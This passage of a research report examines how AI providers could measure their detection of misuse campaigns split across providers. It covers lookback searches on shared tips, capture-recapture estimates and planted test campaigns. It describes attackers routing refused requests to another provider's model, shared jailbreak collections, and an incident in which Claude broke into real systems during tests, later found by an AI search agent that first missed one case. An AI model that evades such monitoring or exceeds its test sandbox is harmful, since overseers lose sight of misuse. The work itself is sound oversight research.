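Private models may leave different traces, such as downloaded weights, local server settings or a record of commands. An investigator who copies only the well-known folders of Claude Code and Codex will miss these traces and may conclude that a split campaign used only one provider. That mistake would make splitting look rarer than it is and add some of the hardest cases to those used to calculate that provider's within-provider recall.

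Results also go out of date. The sessions in the OALABS case used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were at least a generation old when the researchers published in June 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since then, and their monitoring has probably changed too. A score from recovered logs reflects the safeguards in place on the day of each request, so analysts should report those dates with the score.

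The small number of cases also limits this check. Three of the campaigns described here (the breaches of 14 companies, the Mexican breaches and Zerofot) used both Claude and an OpenAI model. If providers had recognised all three without help, the 95% confidence interval for recall would still run from about 29% to 100%. With six recognised out of ten, it would run from about 31% to 83%. Narrowing the interval to ten percentage points on either side could take nearly 100 campaigns, each with authenticated logs and answers from every provider involved. Even then, the interval would account only for chance, not for the bias towards careless attackers.

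## Using shared threat intelligence to find what was missed

Investigators can recover an attacker's logs only if the attacker makes a mistake, but any attacker that one provider catches may also have used another. If the first provider shares an email address or a payment trace, the second can search its old records for the same person. Providers already exchange such tips to stop attacks. With a few extra steps, they could also use them to measure how often the provider receiving a tip had missed the attacker.

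### The lookback procedure

Suppose provider A confirms that a customer is running a fraud and sends provider B a tip. Before opening it, B makes a dated copy of its detection record, showing which accounts it had flagged or banned, when and why, and what its investigators thought the account holders were doing. B's detectors keep running, but nobody may change the copy. Without this copy, an investigator could read the tip, look at an account that B had banned over a stolen card, and mistakenly remember having suspected fraud.

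B then opens the tip and runs a lookback search, which means looking for A's indicators in its old records. The search needs a fixed period, for example from A's first sighting of the attacker to the day of the tip. Otherwise an attacker who moved to B after A's ban would count as a miss, although B had nothing to find before then. Each case gets one of four scores:

| Score | What B finds |
|---|---|
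| Already caught | The frozen record shows that B had recognised its fragment as part of an attack |
| Present but missed | B holds matching activity that it had not recognised |
| Absent | B has complete records for the period and finds no match |
| Impossible to tell | B's records or A's indicators are not good enough to decide |

B's recall on the tipped cases is then:

recall = already caught / (already caught + present but missed)

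Absent cases stay out of the fraction because B cannot detect an attacker who never used its service.

The fake charity shows how the scoring can go wrong. B had banned the gang's three accounts over a stolen card before A's tip arrived, but nobody at B had recognised the fraud. B would score this as a catch if it counts bans but as a miss if it counts recognised fragments, so it has to choose the level of detection before it opens the tip. Provider C had made the pictures of volunteers, but the gang had signed up there with a different email address, so C's search finds nothing. C then scores the case as absent and leaves a real miss out of its recall calculation.

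B should also exclude any case it had already heard about from someone else. Anthropic publishes attackers' domains and network addresses in its threat reports so that other companies can act on them. If B's investigators read a report and B freezes its record a week later, that record can't show whether B would have found those attackers on its own.

### Forty tips, ten of them doubtful

Suppose provider A sends provider B 40 tips in a year, each about a different attacker. B finds that it had already caught 9 of the attackers, had missed 6 that were present, and never had 15 of them on its service. It can't tell for the other 10. Of the 15 attackers B could confirm were present, it had caught 9, so its recall on those cases is 60%.

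Depending on how many of the ten doubtful cases B caught, recall could be anywhere from 9 out of 25 (36%) to 19 out of 25 (76%).

B can narrow this range by noting why each case is doubtful. Suppose that in seven cases B had deleted the customers' logs but kept its list of detections, and the attacker is not on that list. Those seven are either misses or absent. In the other three, B had caught a similar operation but can't confirm that it was the same one, and it found no other trace of the attacker. Those three are either catches or absent. The limits become:

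lowest recall = 9 / (9 + 6 + 7) = 41%

highest recall = (9 + 3) / (9 + 3 + 6) = 67%

Chance adds more uncertainty because B has so few cases. With a 95% confidence interval around each limit, the range runs from about 23% to 84%. Hundreds of tips would reduce the uncertainty from chance, but the uncertainty from doubtful cases would remain unless B kept better records.

The absent cases also help to estimate how many attackers use more than one provider. In this example, 15 of the 40 attackers A caught (38%) had certainly used B, and up to 25 in total (63%) may have. Counts like these would be a start on estimating the share of campaigns that are split, but each case would still need checking, because a person who uses two providers may be running two unrelated campaigns.

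The list of tips cannot measure overall recall. It includes only attackers that A had caught, so at least one provider recognised every campaign on it, and overall recall on the list is always 100%. Estimating how many attackers no provider caught requires a different method.

### The A2Z match

OpenAI has published one match between its cases and another provider's. In early June 2024, it banned a group of accounts that used its models to write comments for fake personas on X and Facebook. Many of the comments praised Azerbaijan, which is why the operation was named "A2Z", but others promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to invest or took sides in European and American politics. This range suggested a commercial operation. According to OpenAI's *Operation "A2Z"* (2024), investigators identified about 150 matching social media accounts and suspected there were more.

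The accounts they had identified then stopped posting for many weeks. Some started again in late August, and a few of the new posts looked AI-generated, but OpenAI's models had not written them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), published the following April, describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake accounts on the same two platforms. Claude wrote replies and decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users. The Hacker News (2025) lists European, Iranian, Emirati and Kenyan interests among those the operation supported or undermined.

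In October 2025, OpenAI announced that the operation Anthropic had exposed was linked to the actor behind A2Z, and credited Anthropic's detailed reporting for the connection. In a lookback test with Anthropic as provider A and OpenAI as provider B, this case would score as "already caught".

If the link is correct, one actor used at least two commercial providers, and both detected that actor. OpenAI has not published its evidence for the link, so outsiders cannot verify it. The public descriptions of the two operations are similar, but that is weak evidence by itself.

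The match doesn't prove that this was a split campaign. Anthropic's announcement gives no start date, so the actor may have used both providers at once or moved to Claude after losing access to OpenAI's models. Neither company has said that Claude wrote the posts of August 2024, and many other models could have written them.

It is also unclear whether the two detections were independent. OpenAI shared information about A2Z with industry peers after the 2024 ban. If Anthropic received it, it may have helped them find the operation. If the actor was already using Claude that summer, Anthropic may have missed the operation for months. To settle this, the companies would have to publish the dates of the actor's first request to Claude and of any tip.

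One catch in one case gives a recall of 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5% to 100%. The estimate is also biased upward, because OpenAI had more reason to announce a match than a search that found nothing.

### Tips in Anthropic's 2026 cases

OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform, which led Anthropic to investigate suspected fake grassroots activity in Kenya. Anthropic found an account whose user had Claude write political posts in batches of exactly 50. Some praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition was falling apart. Anthropic banned the account. The case would score as "present but missed" unless Anthropic had recognised the activity before OpenAI's tip, and Anthropic does not say whether it had.

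This was one of nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report. Anthropic's own detectors and investigators found seven, and a tip from researchers who track Russia's Wagner Group led to the ninth. Seven out of nine does not measure recall, because the nine include only cases that Anthropic knew of and chose to publish.

Counting only the two tips would be just as misleading. Both led to attackers whom Anthropic had apparently missed, so recall would be zero, but companies usually mention a tip only when it leads to something new. If OpenAI had sent a tip about an attacker whom Anthropic had already banned, the published case would probably credit Anthropic's own detection, and a tip that matched nothing would probably not be mentioned.

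The dating-app case was an even better opportunity to measure detection. Anthropic knew that the studio used other companies' models for suggested replies and profile pictures, and it shared its findings with the providers concerned. If the studio bought access from those providers rather than running copies of their models itself, they must have held fragments of the campaign, so none of them could have been scored as absent. Each provider could have reported whether it had recognised its fragment before Anthropic contacted it, which would have directly measured detection of a real split campaign. Anthropic has not published any replies.

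OpenAI shared indicators with partners after banning Russian-speaking malware developers and a group of Korean-language hackers in 2025. It did not report what the partners found in either case.

### What the companies have agreed to share

Six companies have a formal agreement to exchange threat information. They are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* dates from March 2025 and covers three categories:

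- **Vulnerabilities** include jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share information about suspected attackers and technical indicators.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons.

The agreement is voluntary and deliberately narrow. It focuses on major risks to national security and public safety, particularly advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Kenyan posts and the fake dating apps seem to fall outside it, so providers probably shared those tips some other way. A recall figure based only on tips shared under the agreement would therefore be of little use for judging how well providers detect fraud or propaganda.

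The Forum's rules also limit how members may use what they receive. Its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses:

1. threat detection and security
2. safe development of models
3. incident response
4. model evaluations
5. safeguards
6. safety research
7. safety guidance
8. monitoring and detection systems
9. vulnerability assessments

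The first item on the list covers indicators and profiles of attackers, so a lookback search seems to qualify. Using the results to improve a detector would fit the eighth. The list does not expressly include publishing a recall figure, so members might need to agree on that separately.

The Forum has reported progress twice. In February 2026, its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* said that members had exchanged information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks, and that the Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership. The May brief credits the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". The improvements may well be real, but neither document gives the number of tips, matches, misses or negative replies, so readers can't tell how many missed attackers the members found.

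The members also exchange information about model copying, in which a competitor collects a model's answers to train its own. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* (Hindustan Times, April 2026) reports that the three companies use the Forum to detect such attempts. OpenAI confirmed its participation, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Copying would be a good subject for lookback tests because the same copier often wants answers from several leading models. Zhipu, for example, targeted both Claude and another American company's model. But the article gives no count of matches, and people familiar with the effort told reporters that uncertainty about antitrust law limited what the companies shared.

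On 4 August 2026, an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations, including the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, the draft principles include confidential reports of security incidents and near misses, prompt notification of affected organisations, and governance that no single company controls. The organisers had issued an open call for proposals, so the details were not settled.

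SAFE mainly covers AI agents that do something harmful or come close to it, and only some of those incidents would involve a human attacker with accounts at several providers. Its draft principles do not include a count of what each company had detected before a report arrived. But reports of near misses could help with measurement, because companies rarely publish them and they could include attackers who were stopped before anyone was harmed. If SAFE's members also answered each report with one of the four scores, SAFE could produce the missing numbers.

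Governments could supply tips about attackers whom no provider has caught. Providers could score these tips in the same way, with the advantage that the cases would not come from any provider's own detector. However, Hersman (2026) argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that much of what governments know about hostile groups' attempts to use AI is classified, and that in biology, governments and companies have no established way to exchange such information.

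### Attackers who are easy to catch

Tips come from successful detections, so they favour attackers who are easy to catch. Suppose that 100 attackers use both A and B. Half of them are loud, and each provider has an 80% chance of catching them. The other half are quiet, and each provider has a 10% chance. If each provider's chance is the same whether or not the other catches the attacker, A will catch 40 loud attackers and 5 quiet ones and send 45 tips. B will already have caught, on average:

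0.8 × 40 + 0.1 × 5 = 32.5 of the 45 attackers, or 72%

B's true recall across all 100 attackers is 45%. The estimate based on the tips is 27 percentage points too high, even though both companies followed the procedure perfectly.

The bias would be smaller if attackers whose requests to A look suspicious send B requests that look innocent. The virologists' platform split its requests this way, sending a competitor's model the sensitive ones that Claude would refuse. A tip from the provider that received the suspicious requests would test whether the other had detected the attack from an innocent-looking fragment. It would help if providers recorded what each attacker had used them for, and calculated recall separately for cases where B had only a side task.

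An attacker who is easy for a provider to spot may go unnoticed by the public. Anthropic found no sign that the Kenyan posts had reached real people, so a social media company or a journalist might never have sent a tip about them.

### Deleted records and changed identities

B can search only the records it has kept. Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which a provider does not store the content of their requests. The virologists' platform used such a service to hide what its users were asking. Even with a perfect tip, B might not be able to determine what such an account was used for, and it should then score the case as impossible to tell. If B counted every such case as absent, it could raise its measured recall by deleting records sooner.

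Indicators also go out of date. Anthropic shared its findings about the platform with other AI companies, but within weeks of the ban the operator was using subscriptions registered to new identities. A company that searched for the old email addresses would have found only the old accounts. In another case, Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts used by operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and the operators quickly moved to a second pool of accounts.

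Behaviour can be harder to change than an email address. *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes accounts that OpenAI connected to a Russia-origin operation it had exposed a year earlier. But behaviour gives less certain matches. OpenAI found that the Korean-language hackers' working hours, language and themes overlapped with a security company's report on attacks against South Korean embassies. It could not confirm who they were, and found no evidence that its models had produced the malicious programs in that report. In a separate case involving Chinese-language hackers, at least one email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. A shared email address is much stronger evidence than similar behaviour, and a lookback report should distinguish the two.

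Even an exact match can lead to the wrong person. Some of the accounts in the Alibaba case also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, two other Chinese companies, because all three used the same resellers. Anthropic also investigated a reseller whose account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom was writing a grant application for research on poxviruses. If A sends B that reseller's network address, B may find it in the records of someone who has nothing to do with A's attacker. B would then score a miss that never happened, and might ban an innocent customer. Requiring a second, unrelated indicator before scoring a case as present would prevent many of these mistakes, but it would also leave more cases in doubt.

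Searching by affiliation is broader still. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found roughly 35 separate biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This kind of search can give investigators new cases, but a match is not evidence of an attack.

### Legal limits on account data

The most useful indicators are often the hardest to share. An email address or payment record identifies a person, so privacy law may restrict when A can send it and how long B can keep it. Antitrust law is also a concern when the companies are competitors. The Frontier Model Forum warns that legal ambiguity can undermine sharing, and that members will share less if they fear regulatory penalties or lawsuits.

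These limits affect the score as well as the number of tips. If A can only tell B that somebody is mass-producing posts about Kenyan electricity prices, B has to search by content and will find more doubtful cases. Companies can sometimes compare coded versions of their indicators without revealing the originals, but this only matches an email address if the attacker used the same one at both companies. A should record which indicators it had to leave out of each tip, so that B does not score a case as absent when A's lawyers had removed the detail that would have matched.

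### Searches that miss part of the records

A company's search of its own records can fail even when the company knows what it is looking for. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that the tests had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet.

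Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts. In August, while gathering files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and was going to investigate the incidents, Anthropic discovered that the agent had missed a set of transcripts. The missed set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

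These were tests of Anthropic's own models and did not involve attackers with accounts at several providers. A lookback search would usually be harder, because attackers try to hide and the searcher has only someone else's indicators. Even in this easier case, the first search found only three of the four incidents now known. The second search found all four, which is reassuring but limited evidence, because Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search.

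In a lookback test, an incomplete search makes recall look too high. B will usually find its catches, because they are in its frozen record. Its misses are scattered among accounts that nobody had recognised, and any that the search overlooks will count as absent. In the example of 40 tips, B found 6 misses. If its search finds only three quarters of the misses, there were probably 8, and recall on the decided cases falls from 60% (9 of 15) to 53% (9 of 17). If the search finds only half, there were probably 12, and recall is 43% (9 of 21).

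B can estimate how complete its search is by testing it on attackers it already knows. One employee takes the indicators of 50 previously banned attackers and removes every mark of the bans from a copy of the records. A second employee, who doesn't know which accounts belong to those attackers, runs the usual search on the copy. The share found is probably an upper limit on the share of missed attackers the search would find, because B understands its past cases better than the ones it never noticed. B should publish this share with its recall, the number of tips in each of the four categories, and which records it searched.

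## Estimating missed attacks from the overlap between providers' lists

A lookback search shows how many of provider A's attackers provider B had missed, but not how many attackers both missed. Capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals, can estimate that number from two lists made by independent searches. If most of the attackers on one list are also on the other, the two searches have probably found most of the attackers, while a small overlap means that many probably remain unfound.

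*Modern Slavery* (Silverman, 2014) explains the idea by estimating the number of fish in a pond. Someone catches 100 fish, marks them and puts them back. A later catch of 100 includes 20 marked fish. Since a fifth of the second catch is marked, the 100 marked fish are probably about a fifth of all the fish, so the pond holds about 500. The idea predates its use on fish. John Graunt used similar reasoning to estimate London's population in 1661, according to *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021).

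### The formula and its margin of error

Suppose that in one year A finds 60 attackers, B finds 40, and 12 are on both lists. B's list works as a test of A, because A found 12 of the 40 attackers on it, or 30%. If A is just as good at finding the attackers that B missed, then A's 60 are 30% of the total. With n₁ attackers on the first list, n₂ on the second, m on both and N in total:

m / n₂ = n₁ / N

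N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200

This is the Lincoln-Petersen formula. It gives an estimated recall of 30% for A (60 of 200) and 20% for B (40 of 200). Together they found 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different attackers, or 44% of the estimated total, which leaves an estimated 112 that neither found. If each attacker runs one campaign, at least one provider recognised an estimated 44% of these campaigns.

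With so few matches, chance has a large effect on the estimate. If the true total is 200 and the lists have 60 and 40 names, the overlap will usually be between 7 and 17, and the formula will give estimates from 343 down to 141. *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population* cites low overlap between its three sources as a likely reason for its wide margin of error.

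The formula also tends to give totals that are too high when the lists are short, and it has no answer when there are no matches. The statistician Douglas Chapman corrected for this by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end:

N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 61 × 41 / 13 − 1 = 191

An approximate 95% confidence interval for this total runs from about 140 to 295, so the two providers together may have found between 30% and 63% of the attackers. If the lists had no matches, Chapman's version would give a total of 2,500, but this would not be a usable estimate because it would come almost entirely from the 1s that the formula adds to the counts.

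### Wrong matches and wrong entries

The confidence interval covers only luck. It says nothing about mistakes in the lists, which can easily be larger.

Suppose that 24 attackers are on both lists, but the analysts missed half of these matches because the attackers used different email addresses with the two providers. The correct estimate of the total is then 60 × 40 / 24 = 100, not 200. A's recall is 60% instead of 30%, B's is 40% instead of 20%, and together they found 76 of the 100 attackers. Missing half the matches therefore doubles the estimated total and halves each provider's estimated recall. This is probably the most common mistake for AI providers, because attackers readily change identities. False matches have the opposite effect. If the 12 matches in the original example were correct, but the analysts also wrongly matched four pairs of attackers because they used the same reseller,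 the estimated total would fall from 200 to 150.

Everyone on the lists also has to be an attacker. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, which estimates how often medicines damage hospital patients' kidneys, gives as its first condition for the method that all cases are real and that both sources define them in the same way. If 10 of A's 60 attackers and 5 of B's 40 were innocent customers, and none of these was on both lists, the correct total would be 50 × 35 / 12, or about 146. False alarms inflate the estimated total because they lengthen a list without adding matches. They also affect the recall estimates. The formula estimates A's recall as the number of matches divided by the length of B's list, so false alarms on B's list lower the estimate of A's recall but not of B's, and vice versa.

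The lists also need to cover the same period. Suppose 200 attackers are active at any time, but new attackers replace half of them in the middle of the year. If A's list covers January to June and B's covers July to December, only 100 attackers could be on both, and the expected overlap falls from 12 to 6. The formula then gives 400, although only 300 attackers were active over the whole year.

### Careless and careful attackers

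The formula assumes that A is as good at finding the attackers B missed as the ones B caught. This is unlikely if some attackers are careless with every provider. Suppose that 50 careless attackers each have an 80% chance of being on each provider's list, and 150 careful ones each have a 10% chance. On average:

each provider finds 0.8 × 50 + 0.1 × 150 = 55 attackers

both find 0.8² × 50 + 0.1² × 150 = 33.5 attackers

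N = 55 × 55 / 33.5 = 90

The formula gives a total of about 90 attackers when there are 200. This puts each provider's recall at 61% instead of the true 27.5%, and their combined recall at 85% instead of 38%. It also puts the number of attackers still unfound at about 14, when the true number is over 120, nearly all of them careful.

This mistake doesn't shrink as the lists get longer. Binette and Steorts prove that if some people are easier to find than others, and each person is as easy to find for one list as for the other, a two-list estimate from a large population can't be too high and will normally be too low. In one of their examples, the two lists together contain 20% of the population, and the estimate is five ninths of the true total.

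Analysts can reduce the error by estimating each kind of attacker separately. In this example, the formula gives 40 × 40 / 32 = 50 careless attackers and 15 × 15 / 1.5 = 150 careful ones, both correct. But nobody can reliably label attackers as careful or careless, and an estimate based on one or two matches is nearly useless. Providers could at least separate fraud from hacking, or attackers who use coding agents from those who use chat windows.

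When attackers divide their work by how suspicious it looks, the error can go the other way. Suppose 100 attackers send their most suspicious requests to A and the rest to B, while another 100 do the reverse. Each provider catches 50% of the attackers who send it the suspicious requests and 10% of the others. Both lists then have 60 names, with only 10 on both, and the formula gives an estimate of 360 attackers when there are 200. Since both kinds of attacker probably exist, it is hard to tell whether a two-list estimate for AI providers would be too high or too low.

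### Lists made after sharing

Suppose A sends B its 60 names, and B uses them to find and ban 20 attackers it would otherwise have missed. B's list grows from 40 to 60 and the overlap from 12 to 32. The formula now gives 60 × 60 / 32, or about 113 attackers instead of 200, and A's estimated recall rises from 30% to 53% although A found nobody new.

In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) call such cases "precaptured" and compare them to fish set aside from the first catch and then counted in the second. The match comes from the tip, so it gives no information about how many attackers are still hidden. Sharing can also make the overlap too small, and the estimated total too high, if B's investigators skip anyone A has already exposed in a public report.

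B can avoid the first problem by using the dated copy of its detection record that it makes for a lookback test and leaving out any attacker it learned about from A. Jones, Hickman and colleagues recommend recording the source and date of each case so that analysts can remove probable precaptures. Removing such cases is harder when both providers learned of an attacker from the same outsider. If a security company tips off A and B about an attacker on the same day, the attacker appears on both lists although neither provider found it independently.

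### Attackers who use only one provider

An attacker who has never used provider B can't be on B's list, however good B's detectors are. The standard method requires that every person could appear on any combination of the lists, so the count should exclude such attackers.

Suppose lookback searches show that 20 of A's 60 attackers never used B and that 10 of B's 40 never used A. That leaves lists of 40 and 30, still with 12 matches:

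N = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100 attackers who used both providers

A's recall for this group is 40% and B's is 30%, and together they found 58 of the 100. The earlier total of 200 was twice the number who used both providers. It was not a count of any real group, and it didn't measure how many used only one provider.

The 100 attackers matter most here because they include everyone who runs a split campaign across A and B. The number of split campaigns could be lower than 100, since some of these attackers may use the two providers for unrelated campaigns, or higher, if some run more than one. If a lookback search misses an attacker's second account, the count will wrongly exclude that attacker. The method gives no information about attackers who use only private models, because they can't appear on any provider's list.

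### What a third list adds

Analysts can't tell from two lists alone whether the searches were independent. With a third list, from provider C, they can test for some kinds of dependence and correct for them.

Three lists divide the known attackers into seven groups: those on A's list alone, B's alone or C's alone, those on each of the three pairs of lists, and those on all three. Analysts usually fit a log-linear model, which describes the logarithm of each group's expected size as the sum of a constant, one term for each list, one for each pair of lists and one for all three together. The term for a pair measures how much more or less often attackers appear on both lists than they would by chance. The term for A and B will be positive if both providers often catch the same careless people.

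That makes eight terms, but there are only seven groups to estimate them from. The usual solution is to set the term for all three lists to zero. The number of attackers on no list is then:

missed by all = (on all three × A only × B only × C only) / (A and B only × A and C only × B and C only)

Suppose C has the same chance as A and B of catching careless and careful attackers. On average, 25.75 attackers will be on all three lists, 7.75 on each pair of lists but not the third, and 13.75 on each list alone. The formula gives an estimate of 144 attackers missed by all three providers, but the true number is 110. Adding the 90 they found gives a total of 234, which is too high but much closer to the true total of 200 than the two-list estimate of 90.

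The improvement depends on how likely providers are to catch the careful attackers. If each provider has a 2% chance of catching them instead of 10%, the same three-list formula gives a total of 67. The lists would then consist almost entirely of careless attackers, and the model would extrapolate from them to everyone else.

More lists may not help much. In Binette and Steorts' calculations, adding a third list reduced the error considerably, but adding three more made hardly any difference. Even when people differed only moderately in how easy they were to find, the estimated total was about half the true total.

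### What no number of lists can settle

Adding lists gives more groups to count, but there is always one more term to estimate than there are groups. K lists give 2ᴷ − 1 groups of known people and need 2ᴷ terms, so five lists give 31 groups and need 32 terms. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies the method to deaths in Gaza, removes the extra term by making the standard assumption that the term for all the lists together is zero.

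The data can't test that assumption, because it concerns people who are on no list. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) point out in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that two models can match the known cases equally well and still give totals that differ by any amount. They re-examined four lists that together contained 4,400 civilians killed in the Kosovo war. The standard assumption gave an estimate of 16,941 deaths. The estimate was 9,691 when they instead assumed that two of the lists, both based on interviews with refugees, were independent of each other. The researchers preferred the second assumption because the two interview projects covered similar areas and had made no effort to include or avoid the same witnesses.

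They could argue from records of how each organisation had worked. AI providers publish very little about how they find attackers, so an outsider would have no similar basis for choosing. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise against publishing any estimate when nobody can justify an assumption.

A less drastic option is to publish the estimate under several assumptions. With two lists, the unknown quantity is A's odds of catching an attacker whom B caught, divided by A's odds of catching one whom B missed. The formula assumes that this odds ratio is 1. All the rows below fit the original lists of 60 and 40 with 12 matches.

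| Odds ratio | Missed by both | Total | Share found by at least one provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56 | 144 | 61% |
| 1 | 112 | 200 | 44% |
| 2 | 224 | 312 | 28% |
| 4 | 448 | 536 | 16% |
| 9 | 1,008 | 1,096 | 8% |

The last row is not an absurd case. In the example with careless and careful attackers, the true odds ratio is about 9.

### Counting phishing scams

The method has been used before in computer security. In *Fishing for phishes*, Weaver and Collins (2007) applied it to phishing sites, the fake web pages that criminals use to steal passwords, by comparing two reports of such sites over 80 days. They expected some of the problems described above, because phishers try to evade detection and each report might favour certain kinds of site.

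Weaver and Collins grouped phishing attempts that behaved alike into scams, and separately counted netblocks, which are groups of 256 neighbouring internet addresses. They estimated that the reports had captured about 40% of scams but 80% of the netblocks involved. The difference may arise because a single netblock can host several scams, and detecting any one of them could expose the netblock. AI providers could get a similar gap if one study matched network addresses and another matched campaigns.

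### Counting victims of modern slavery

A better-documented example is modern slavery, whose victims are hidden because others control them. In 2013 the UK's National Crime Agency knew of 2,744 potential victims. Silverman, then chief scientific adviser to the Home Office, sorted them into five lists by who had reported them: local authorities, charities and similar groups, police, other government bodies, or the public. Only 221 people were on more than one list. He used these overlaps to estimate a total of 10,000 to 13,000 victims, so the authorities knew of roughly 20% to 30% of them. The government used the estimate in the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

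The lists were not independent. People known to a local authority were more likely to be known to the police and to charities, and Silverman suggested this might be because these organisations refer people to one another. People reported by the public were less likely to be on most of the other lists. His model allowed for dependence between six of the ten pairs of lists, but had no terms for larger combinations. He called the findings tentative and warned that undetected matches could make the estimated total slightly too high.

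Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, showed that the estimate depends heavily on which terms the model includes. Silverman had started with a simple model and added terms for pairs of lists while they improved the fit. Whitehead and colleagues started with terms for all pairs and all groups of three, then removed those that improved the fit too little. This equally conventional procedure gave an estimate of 5,552 victims, with a 95% confidence interval of 4,407 to 7,485, which did not overlap with Silverman's.

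The critics also simulated 10,000 data sets with known true answers and applied Silverman's procedure to each. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the truth only 39.1% of the time. They concluded that the method was unsuitable for this purpose and suggested following the number of known victims instead. That number is also flawed, because it rises when detection improves, as Anthropic's count of banned accounts may have done.

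Researchers who used the method published a rebuttal, and Binette and Steorts later tried to test the method against known totals. They treated one organisation's list as the whole population and used the other lists to estimate its size. For example, local authorities had reported 94 people, of whom 40 also appeared on other lists, so a good method should produce an estimate near 94 from how the other lists overlap on those 40. Across lists from the UK, the Netherlands and Australia, the most accurate method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true number about 90% of the time.

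Three AI providers could run this test on their own lists, but passing it would be weak evidence. In the example with careless and careful attackers, C's list contains 55 people on average, and the overlap between A and B within that list gives an estimate of 44, an error of about 20%. The error for the whole population is larger, at 55%, because most of the careful attackers are on nobody's list and the test leaves them out. Binette and Steorts acknowledge the same limitation in their results.

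The method has stayed in use despite the dispute. *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery*, Silverman's own later re-analysis, found that a small share of the possible models gave rather different estimates, and that other fitting methods could select one of these models. A review published as the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025) still recommends the method as the cheapest and least biased way to estimate the national total. It also recommends that the Home Office stop merging repeated referrals of the same person into a single record, because merging destroys the overlaps that capture-recapture relies on. AI providers that build a shared database of attackers could easily make the same mistake, because a single entry per attacker is useful for investigators.

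### Comparing lists without revealing them

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for the misuse of AI services. The A2Z match between OpenAI and Anthropic is a single recapture, and neither company has published comparable lists or a count of all their matches.

To produce an estimate, two providers need only the length of each list and the number of matches. They don't have to show each other the names. Simply exchanging coded email addresses is not safe enough, because anyone who knows the code can apply it to millions of likely addresses and see which ones match. A technique called private set intersection prevents this by using two secret keys:

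1. Both providers convert each email address into a large number by the same public rule.
2. A raises each of its numbers to a secret power, keeps only the remainder after division by a very large prime, and sends the results to B.
3. B does the same to A's results with its own secret power, shuffles them and sends them back.
4. B also sends A its own list, coded with B's power, and A applies its power to that.
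5. A counts how many numbers are in both doubly coded lists.

The order of the two powers makes no difference, so the same address always ends up as the same number. In a small example with the prime 23, A's power of 3 turns 5 into 10, and B's power of 4 turns 10 into 18. If B goes first, 5 becomes 4 and then 18. With a large enough prime, neither company can feasibly work out the other's secret power. Because B shuffled A's list, A learns how many addresses match but not which ones.

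This privacy also prevents anyone from inspecting the matches. Ordinary versions of the method match only identical entries, and they count an attacker with five shared addresses as five matches unless the providers first agree on how to combine them. If exact matching finds only three quarters of the true overlap, the estimated total will be a third too high. The providers couldn't detect this error from the count alone, so they would need to test their matching on attackers already known to have used both services. They also have to trust each other's lists, since B could add the address of someone who interests it and see whether the count rises.

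## Running a joint exercise with planted attacks

Providers' lists contain only attackers whom somebody found. In a joint exercise, the organisers write harmless, scripted imitations of attacks, called planted campaigns, and run them among the ordinary customers of several AI providers. They then count how many the providers recognise. Because the organisers know about every planted campaign, they can also count the ones that no provider notices. The main weakness is that the result applies to the organisers' scripts, and real attackers may behave differently.

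### Scripts and a sealed ledger

An independent team with no members from the providers should write the scripts. They can start from published cases, such as the dating-app studio or the propagandist who moved to other tools after a refusal. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, tests security products in a similar way. Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes three stages. Analysts study a real group of attackers, a second team builds the imitation, and detection engineers check what a product should detect and which data would show it. The last check is especially important for split campaigns, because some fragments may contain no evidence of an attack.

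Nobody outside the exercise should be at risk. The fake charity's donation page would run on a private server, and the only donors would be the organisers, paying with test money. In an imitation break-in, the organisers would own every machine. The scripts also can't ask a model for anything dangerous in itself, so the organisers would learn little about how well providers detect requests such as those for help with a biological weapon.

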